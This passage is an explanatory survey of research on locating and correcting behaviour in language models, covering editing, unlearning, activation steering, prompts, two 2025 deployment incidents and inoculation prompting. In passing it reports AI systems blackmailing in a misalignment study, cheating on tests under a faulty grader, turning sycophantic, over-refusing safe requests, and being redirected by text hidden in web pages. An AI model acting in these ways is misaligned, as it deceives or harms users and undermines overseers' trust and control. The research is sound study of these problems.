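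Tracing did better in this comparison than Hase and colleagues' result might suggest. Across editing methods in GPT-2 XL, the shortcut's overall score was only about 2% higher than that of layers chosen by tracing, and tracing did better than choosing at random. Tracing results averaged over many facts can therefore identify a reasonable layer for the model as a whole, as Meng and colleagues had found, but tracing apparently can't identify which layer suits a particular fact.

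### When random places work as well

Facts are convenient to study because each has a short right answer. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to toxic language. They collected about 1,300 innocent-looking prompts that often led GPT-2 XL to write something toxic, and tracing pointed to the first six layers. They then edited the model to respond with a stock refusal.

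Before editing, 62.9% of the continuations were toxic. Editing several layers chosen by tracing reduced this to 53.4%, and editing several random layers reduced it to 28.6%. But the random edits damaged the writing, and some of the output degenerated. Tracing was more useful when the researchers deleted the toxic response without specifying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion at the traced layers left slightly more toxicity than deletion at random early layers (22% against 19%) but did less harm to the text. The researchers tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited, so the lower rates may not carry over to new prompts.

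Researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading this inference can be. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the small units that make up its attention layers, as the likely location of truthfulness. Shifting the activity of those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of shift at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

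Wang and Veitch suspected that the shift itself was the problem, because it came from the same measurements used to choose the heads. They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as adjusting all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective on their own. None of the five had stood out in the probes. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour is located unless someone has made an equal effort elsewhere and failed. Watching the "truthfulness heads" would also be a poor safeguard, since a change elsewhere could make the model less truthful.

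### Removing knowledge from a known location

One defence of localization is that the methods for finding a fact are still too crude. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on questions about invented authors. When training on the authors that the models would later have to forget, they updated only a random 10% of the feed-forward units that supposedly store facts. They then ran four unlearning methods, either on those units or on an equal number of others.

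Knowing the true location gave no significant advantage with any method in either model. The other units gave an equally good balance between forgetting the chosen authors and remembering everything else. When the researchers used three published localization methods on normally trained models, random units did slightly better than the units those methods picked.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar design in *LACUNA*. They put personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Existing unlearning methods changed those weights barely more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the most accurate method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. It removed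 the addresses about as well as the best existing method and did less harm to the rest of the model.

The bigger difference appeared after the researchers trained each model a little on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. The method confined to the right weights leaked the fewest. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten knowledge came back, so the two results can both be right. Location may matter little for suppressing an answer but more for keeping it suppressed. The evidence for this is limited, because one existing method resisted the attack equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers, and the main comparison was between different unlearning methods rather than the same method applied in the right and wrong places.

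In both experiments, researchers had also confined the knowledge to certain weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately confine sensitive data this way so that they know where to look later. How much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and unlearning methods constant, varied only the model, and found less collateral damage in models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate.

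The method used to locate a fact may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports stark differences between edits depending on how their locations were found. The paper distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later layers that extract it for the answer. Tracing the output can identify either kind, but if an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact stays in the model and someone could still recover it another way.

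Localization can be fast. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), finding the parts of an 8-billion-weight model that carry an unwanted capability took 14 minutes. The whole removal was about 34 times faster than retraining all the weights, which took 18.5 hours. But unlearning without localization also avoids retraining, so this comparison doesn't show how much localization helped.

### Training only the located layers

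Developers more often want to correct a habit than a fact. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one. The researchers located the decision to ask by steering, which meant altering the models' internal activity at different layers until the question disappeared. They then trained two versions of each of five models on the same corrections. In one version, training could change only the layers around that decision, and in the other it could change all of them.

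A version passed if it at least halved both the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in and the supervisor's overall workload. It also had to still ask nearly all of its questions about requests that really were ambiguous, and lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for every model except Gemma.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
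|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, localized training adjusted 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and cut the supervisor's workload by about 85%. Training all the layers cut it nearly as much, but the model also stopped asking 11 to 14 of every 100 or so legitimate questions. This is good evidence that a narrow change can have fewer side effects. In the other models, training all the layers was safer. After localized training, Gemma stopped asking questions altogether, even about ambiguous requests, and Mistral-Nemo stopped asking at least half of its legitimate questions in every run.

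An experiment with Gemma suggests why. When training could change only 3 of its 26 layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers it learned never to ask, and with 18 it learned to ask only when the request was ambiguous. A simple rule apparently takes fewer layers to learn than a rule with a condition, so training too few layers can teach the model a cruder rule than the one intended.

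Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would suit localized training. They first wrote a rule based on the geometry of the models' internal activity, then one based on how deep in the network the decision lay. Both rules failed on new models, and the researchers chose not to fit a third. For now, a developer would have to train both versions and compare them. The experiments used a small artificial environment, and eight of the thirteen model families considered were unsuitable for the study.

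The team had originally meant to correct a different habit. In 45% to 67% of runs, agents asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked it again. This turned out to come from the software around the model, which wasn't showing it its own earlier question, rather than from the weights. When the researchers added the question to the prompt, the repetition stopped completely in both models they tested.

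## Steering internal activity at the place where a decision is made

Zavattari and colleagues steered their agents only to find where the decision to ask a question lay, and then retrained the weights. Steering can also be the correction itself. The simplest form takes the list of numbers that stands for one token at a chosen layer, *h*, and adds a second list, *v*, multiplied by a strength, α:

*h′ = h + αv*

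The later layers then work from *h′* instead of *h*. A positive α strengthens whatever *v* stands for, and a negative α weakens it.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes the usual way to find *v*, which is to compare examples. To make the pharmacy's assistant more cautious, a developer could collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one careful and one careless, and record the model's activity on each. *v* is the average activity on the careful answers minus the average on the careless ones. If one number in the list averages 2.0 on the careful answers and 0.5 on the careless ones, its entry in *v* is 1.5. Any other difference between the two groups, such as length, also ends up in *v*.

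Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers call each entry a feature and often label it by looking at the texts that activate it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of such dictionaries for the Qwen models, describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the features by how active they were, found a Chinese-language feature near the top and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped. The feature that revealed the fault was also a good place to correct it, but this is a single example that the team chose as an illustration.

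### Where five models write a wrong sign

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar tested this more systematically in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), using mistakes caused by one wrong character. The first task was to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number calculated by adding and subtracting products in a fixed pattern. Qwen-2.5-72B got every product and sum right but wrote a minus where the pattern required a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied.

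The researchers collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions from five open models with 14 to 72 billion weights. They replayed each solution to the model that had written it, stopping just before the sign. Then they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer, to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. They defined the sign's lead as the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign, and took the layer with the largest lead as the location of the decision.

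In every model and both tasks, 70% to 100% of the errors peaked in the last quarter of the network. Most correct signs also peaked there, except in one model's determinants. The same few layers contributed most to both errors and correct signs. Deciding late is therefore a general property of writing signs, not specific to errors.

To change the sign, the researchers needed a direction that stood for "minus". They took it from the model's output step, which has a list of numbers for each token, by subtracting the list for "+" from the list for "−" and scaling the result, *d*, to length 1. They then steered with a variant of the basic formula:

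*h′ = h − α(h·d)d*

Here *h* is the output of the steered layer, and *h·d* measures how far it points towards minus. Setting α to 1 removes the component in that direction, and setting it to 3 reverses the component and doubles its size. The researchers chose two late layers in each model using the first 1,000 cases, and fixed their predictions before scoring the remaining 2,253. The table shows the results for the held-out cases at α = 3. All columns are for determinants except the one labelled integration.

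| Model | Errors decided late | Minuses flipped in wrong solutions | The same, integration | Correct minuses broken | Correct pluses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% | 81% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

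(The first column includes the earlier cases as well.)

Phi-4 had the most sharply localized decision, with 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking late, and it was the hardest model to steer. The researchers had predicted this from the first batch. In the other models, pushing the activity equally far in a random direction flipped 1 of 923 cases, so the flips from steering depended on the direction and did not come from general disturbance.

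Some of the percentages rest on few cases. Llama's 93% is 13 of 14, and Qwen had only 25 cases in each task. Every model also scored at least 70% on localization, so the scores varied too little to predict much, much as in Hase and colleagues' editing experiments. "Late" is also imprecise, since the last quarter of Llama contains 20 layers. Phi-4 shows that a well-located decision can resist steering, but five models are too few to establish how closely location and steerability are related in general.

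### A direction that means "minus"

Steering also damaged correct answers, which makes the flips look less useful. In Llama, it flipped 42 of 121 minus signs in wrong determinant solutions, and 33 of those flips were repairs. The same steering broke 74 of 76 correct minus signs and none of 54 correct plus signs. The direction represented "minus" but did not distinguish mistaken minus signs from correct ones.

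The side effects exceed the improvement, so the leverage is negative. The balance would be worse in ordinary use, where a competent model writes far more correct minuses than wrong ones. Mistral also lost most of its correct pluses, presumably because at this strength the formula can reverse a layer's output regardless of the output's direction.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to repair errors by replacing the output of one late layer with its average over correct solutions in which the model had written the same sign. In Llama this fixed 8 of 189 errors at one layer and none at another. The late layers seem to do much the same thing whether the sign they write is right or wrong, which would explain why the replacement rarely helped. We don't yet know whether some other direction separates correct minuses from mistaken ones.

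### Why a located decision can resist steering

Layers can be redundant, as genes and training documents can. Suppose five late layers each add 3 to the lead of a wrong minus sign, while a sixth subtracts 5. The lead is 15 − 5 = 10, so the model writes a minus. Removing any one of the five lowers the lead to 7, and the model still writes a minus. Tested one at a time, each layer has an explanatory importance of 0%. But removing four of the five makes the lead 3 − 5 = −2, and the sign changes.

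Llama's integration errors followed this pattern. The wrong sign led the correct one by 14.6 on average. Removing the sign direction from the most influential layer reduced that lead by 3.5, and removing it from five late layers reduced it by 7.1, compared with an average of 0.3 for random sets of five layers. Removing it from the five late layers still flipped the sign in only 1 of 21 errors. In Phi-4, about fifteen layers pushed towards the written sign, and the two steered layers supplied only 19% of that push in determinants and 26% in integration.

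When one layer is removed, the others may also change what they add, which researchers call self-repair. In the invented case, if the remaining four layers respond by adding 3.5 each, removing one layer lowers the lead from 10 to 9 instead of 7. Agarwal and colleagues see signs of this in several models, but simple redundancy explains much of their evidence. In Qwen's determinants, for example, removing any single layer lowered the lead by at most 0.46, and removing five together lowered it by 2.52. Five separate effects of 0.46 would add up to 2.3, which is most of that drop.

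A stronger hint comes from Phi-4, where replacing the outputs of the fifteen most influential layers with averages *raised* the wrong sign's lead by 2.2 in integration. The researchers suspect that removing these outputs released opposing signals, but they leave this for later work. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a similar problem with features. Suppressing one feature did little, which the paper attributes to the others compensating, but suppressing several at once made the model's writing collapse.

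Some layers also work against each other. Two of Qwen's late layers always push towards minus, even when the model correctly writes a plus. A layer between them pushes back, most strongly in the cases that end in a plus. Qwen makes its errors when the push towards minus isn't opposed strongly enough. The effect of steering the two late layers therefore depends partly on the layer between them, which isn't steered.

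Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers with a fixed push, like Qwen's, are easier to steer than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their results don't fit this suggestion well, because in both tasks steering flipped a larger share of Llama's errors than of Qwen's, even though Llama has the clearest amplifier.

The size of the lead explains more. Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for most of the other models' errors and no more than 3 for Mistral's. Logits are logarithmic, so a lead of 6 makes the written sign about 400 times as probable as the other, and a lead of 17.8 makes it about 54 million times as probable. Steering at α = 3 also cut Phi-4's leads proportionally, to a little over half their size, so a lead of 17.8 fell to about 10 and the model still wrote the same sign. In the first batch, the only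 two errors that flipped had leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

Steering along the direction does affect Phi-4 when it is strong enough. At α = 12, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering another flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. Choosing the strength separately for each case flipped 7 of 16. The lead can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary steering flipped three of Qwen's first ten integration errors, although their median lead was 17.3, close to that of Phi-4's determinant errors.

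The layer where a decision becomes visible may also be the wrong layer to steer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering on behaviours such as sycophancy and found that the best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three models and 63% to 70% of the way through a fourth, all before the last quarter. Steering in the middle of the network may work better because the remaining layers can build on the change, although nobody has tested this on the sign errors.

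### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

A feature's label can also differ from the effect of strengthening it. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, then expect strengthening it to produce the same thing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that an attempt to steer a model towards "pigeon" made it write "American Robin" at every strength tried.

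In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. A high score means that the feature responds to the same tokens that its direction favours.

The output score measures what happens when someone strengthens the feature. The researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and increased the feature strongly. They then took the highest-ranked of the 20 listed tokens and calculated:

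*P = (1 − r ÷ N) × p*

Here *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank among all possible next tokens, and *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature strengthened minus *P* without the strengthening. It is close to 1 if strengthening the feature makes one of its words almost certain to come next.

In a Gemma 2 model, a feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it greatly made the model write "school school school", apparently continuing as if it had just read "primary". A feature for "hair" had the reverse pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

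The difference arises because the layers have different roles. Features in the first half of the network mostly recorded what the model had read, and later layers used that record to choose a continuation, usually a different word. Features that directly promoted words were concentrated in the last third. Features in the middle scored low on both measures, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

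### What better features achieved

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Another model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low rating on any one makes the overall score low.

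| Method, applied to Gemma 2 9B | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 |
| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 |

These figures are for features from layer 20. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but some of it came from rerunning the test, perhaps because they had to sample new instructions. Filtering alone raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose features failed the filter, so a developer who needs one of those concepts gets no benefit from filtering.

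In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the choice of features further. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept only those with a high enough output score, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the same model and reported a score of 1.079, so the high prompting baseline was not due to chance.

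Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This matters when judging how well researchers understand features, but less to an operator who wants the method that works best.

Choosing where to steer helps on average. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering individual numbers within the activity chosen by a localization score gave an average accuracy of 84.0% on reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with 79.1% for numbers chosen at random. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used steering directions to find the attention heads and units most aligned with a behaviour, then edited the weights of those parts. Unlike steering, the edit stays in the model. At the same level of general performance, the edited models scored 17.2% higher on safety than the best ordinary steering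 method.

Rankings are only a rough guide to which features steer best. Liu and colleagues kept the 50 features that a standard score ranked highest and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the 100 highest-ranked features.

### Steering that works without explaining

Steering can also succeed through a feature that explains little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in a small Gemma model that is active when a question names a person, film or place the model lacks information about. Earlier researchers had found that strengthening this feature made the model decline to answer nearly every question about such names, so the feature appeared to be the mechanism that detects when the model lacks information.

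Che and Li took the feature's value from a question about an unknown name and used it in a matching question about a known one. If the feature were the mechanism, the model should have started to decline, but its answers barely changed. Only values far above any that the feature reached on ordinary questions had a large effect. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a direction for refusing instructions, so the test can work.

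Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap in two tasks. They steered Llama to translate words from English into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. The steering that worked was 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activity for Llama and 77 times for Qwen. Steering by a natural amount did almost nothing. They chose both settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical.

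In another experiment, they trained models to write down an intermediate state while working through a sequence of moves. When they edited one model's internal record of that state but left the written text unchanged, the model computed its next step from the edited state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the puzzle. Edits of the same size in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. Steering can therefore work through the model's own computation, but a changed answer alone doesn't show that it did.

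An operator who only wants more "I don't know" answers may not care which of these is happening. But a very large push puts the model in a state that ordinary testing never covers, so the operator has to test for side effects with the steering on.

### Predicting the result from a small push

If location is a poor guide to where to steer, a developer could apply a small amount of steering and measure the effect. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared the two approaches on 3,000 questions from nine datasets. For each question, they built steering directions from statements of the right answer and of a wrong one, then measured how steering changed the model's relative preference for the right answer.

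The researchers also measured whether steering damaged the model's answers to other questions. In one example, the target question was how long a highly polarized molecule takes to reach a certain level of polarization, with 72.0 and 56.6 seconds as the candidate answers. The other two were a neighbouring question about a related property of the same molecule and a general question about the name of Newton's first law. The researchers counted steering as clean if it moved the preference on the target question without much harm to the other two. They set the thresholds using the effects of random directions.

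Clean steering was rare. The best method achieved it at some tested strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. Predicting which cases would work is useful because most attempts fail.

The researchers tried to predict the effects, including the damage, of pushes with strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. They started with the model's original preferences and basic facts such as the layer and subject. They then added either static localization, such as how well the activity separated right statements from wrong ones, or the response to a trial push with a strength of 0.1. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a case where the effect occurs above one where it doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing.

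| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original preferences and basic facts | 0.686 |
| The same, plus static localization | 0.688 |
| The same, plus the trial push | 0.848 |

Across all the models and ways of dividing the data, static localization added an average of 0.002 and the trial push added 0.177. But the trial push had an advantage because the researchers measured it on the same questions as the stronger pushes. The result therefore shows that a small response predicts a larger one on the same question, but not that it predicts the response to a new question. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that a direction's influence depends on context, so a developer would probably need to repeat the trial for each kind of question.

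Static readings may do better at the easier task of choosing a layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens, also used in the sign study, to predict which layers would respond to steering in five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a correlation of −0.706 between a layer's sensitivity to disturbance and the success of steering there, so steering tended to work less well in more sensitive layers. Measuring that sensitivity requires disturbing the model, so it is not a static reading. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the beginning of a steered answer to predict whether the answer is worth finishing.

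Jing and colleagues also built a program that made two trial pushes and then either chose a strength or left the model alone. On 100 new questions, it left the model alone in 45% of cases when the aim was to weaken an answer. It harmed neighbouring questions in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% when the same strength was always used. It needed about 2.5 steered runs per case, while testing every strength would have taken 26. Its overall benefit over no steering was small when weakening an answer and too small to distinguish from zero when strengthening one.

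The three models in the study had only 1.7 to 3 billion weights and had not been trained as assistants. The main results also measure which of two supplied answers the models preferred. When the models wrote freely, steering often changed the text but did not reliably correct wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues used much larger models, but their measure, a single sign in a replayed solution, was just as narrow. They couldn't score complete solutions on a large scale because strongly steered models often failed to reach a readable final answer.

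## Prompts: cheap changes and how far they reach

Any operator can rewrite a system prompt, while steering requires access to the model's internals. Prompting also outperformed steering on AxBench. Editing the prompt takes minutes and affects the next conversation. Restoring the old text undoes the change completely because the weights never changed.

A prompt works only through what training has already taught the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked a base model in several ways to write code that cheats on its tests, and none of the requests produced cheating. They think the requests failed because the model had never been trained to follow instructions.

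People who call prompts shallow may mean that there is a limit to what an instruction can achieve, that it fades in long conversations, that it fails in situations its writer didn't foresee, or that other text easily overrides it. The first claim is about how large an instruction's effect can be, and the others are about whether the effect persists. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

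### How much an instruction can achieve

In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, the source of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic also added explicit instructions against such behaviour to the system prompt. The instructions made blackmail less common but did not end it. An instruction may have no effect if training has rewarded the opposite, as Zhao and colleagues found when they told a model trained with a faulty grader not to cheat.

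Different wording might have worked better in either case, so these trials don't show the most a prompt can do. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) come closer in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* by testing many wordings. They ran prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, on 13 models to see whether a prompt helps a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only makes it more likely to refuse both.

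Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

*discriminability = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))*

A model with higher discriminability is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a model with a lower criterion refuses more readily. The criterion averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a discriminability of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

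Discriminability changed much less, and the direction of the change varied between models. Discriminability was higher under the prompts that put answering first (2.46) than under those that asked for evidence (2.25). The results are less certain for the three most advanced models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each answered only about 30 requests.

This suggests that telling the pharmacy's assistant to be careful with medicines would make it warn more often without making it much better at knowing when to warn. But the prompts in this study only told the models what to prioritize and gave them no new facts. If the pharmacy listed the dangerous drug combinations in its system prompt, the assistant might well become better at spotting them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information from the prompt that they had not learned in training.

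The number of instructions also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 80 rules or more, practically no essay followed all of them, whatever the format of the list. Following every rule is a strict standard, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time.

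Current models can follow some instructions very reliably. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of instructions about when to ask for clarification and when to proceed. Zavattari and colleagues had earlier retrained much smaller models to correct similar behavior.

### Long conversations

The model still reads the system prompt as the conversation grows, but the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they paid less attention to the opening text.

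*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. The user began with a style or format instruction, such as making every response snarky, and then asked everyday questions. Between the first and last replies, the models' accuracy in following the instruction fell by an average of 26%. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction, 25% with three at the start, and 40% when they were added one at a time. These instructions were in the user's messages, and models may follow a system prompt more consistently.

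Shorter conversations show less fading. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 turns. At the average rate in *SEQUOR*, the loss over those six turns would be only about 3%, so the two results are close. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), adherence levelled off after the second turn, and *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift stays within bounds instead of growing steadily. An instruction's effect may therefore weaken without disappearing.

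Repeating the instruction may help. When the simulated user in *SEQUOR* replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, although it then often fell faster than before. An operator's software could easily repeat important instructions every few turns. Steering can fade too. *DIAL* (2026) found that its own steering method, applied to every token, weakened over ten turns, and that training on long contexts reduced this weakening.

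### Situations the writer didn't foresee

There is less evidence on new situations. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote each of their prompts at three levels of detail. The vaguest only named a priority, such as safety. The next also stated when the priority applied, and the most detailed added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure whether a request is safe. A default like this lets a prompt's writer deal with cases that nobody thought of.

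Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse but did not reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. A pharmacy that told its assistant not to answer when unsure might prevent some dangerous replies about drugs its prompt didn't mention, but it would also turn away more customers with harmless questions. However, the study used standard sets of requests. A more direct test would be to write an instruction for one kind of situation and measure its effect in another.

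### Conflicting instructions

Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others. A system prompt should normally outrank the user's message, and both should outrank text that the model finds in a document or web page. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) calls this ordering the instruction hierarchy. If models followed it reliably, neither a customer nor a sentence hidden in a web page could get the pharmacy's assistant to break its safety rules.

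*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy brittle, citing several evaluations in which models followed a user's request over the system prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models respond more to signs of authority or expertise than to an instruction's formal priority. Models learn the hierarchy in training, so an operator can only partly make up for its weaknesses by wording prompts more firmly.

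Someone who can edit the system prompt doesn't need to override it. Edits take effect at once, which is useful in an emergency but risky when an edit is careless or malicious. Two incidents from 2025 show both the benefit and the risk.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

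OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Most of the company's tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

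The prompt was the quickest place to intervene, even though the probable cause was in the rewards. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much the new prompt helped, and it soon replaced the faulty weights with older ones. This rollback took only a day because the older weights were still available, but it also removed the update's intended improvements, including those to memory and the freshness of its data. Neither step corrected the rewards for future models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, its training methods and its system prompts.

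### Grok's edited prompt

A few weeks later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, including a request for a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours. It quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

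If xAI's account is right, the change to the prompt explains nearly all of the change in the model's behavior from the day before. Restoring the old prompt would then fully fix the problem, whereas OpenAI's new prompt had to counteract a habit in the weights. Training still played a part, because it had produced a model that would follow such an instruction even in a conversation about baseball.

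But restoring the text doesn't prevent the next bad edit. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. After the May incident, the company published Grok's system prompts and, according to Space Daily, promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it also planned safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. These measures slow prompt changes, but even with an hour-long review, the prompt would still be much easier to change than the weights.

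### Instructions that change what a model learns

In all these cases, the instruction was present while people were using the model, but an instruction present during training can have a lasting effect on the weights. Inoculation prompting uses this to limit the damage from bad training examples. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model on the examples and then removes the instruction.

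Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method with mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

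Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability *p*. Training on a Spanish answer uses the loss −log *p*, which pushes the model's score for Spanish up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If *p* might be 0.01 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns to use them. The model can also learn to associate Spanish with the instruction, and stop using Spanish when the instruction is removed.

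Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow sets of examples, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but they misbehaved much less often on unrelated questions. A more specific instruction, saying that the model's code often had a subtle error, also worked. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error didn't work, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

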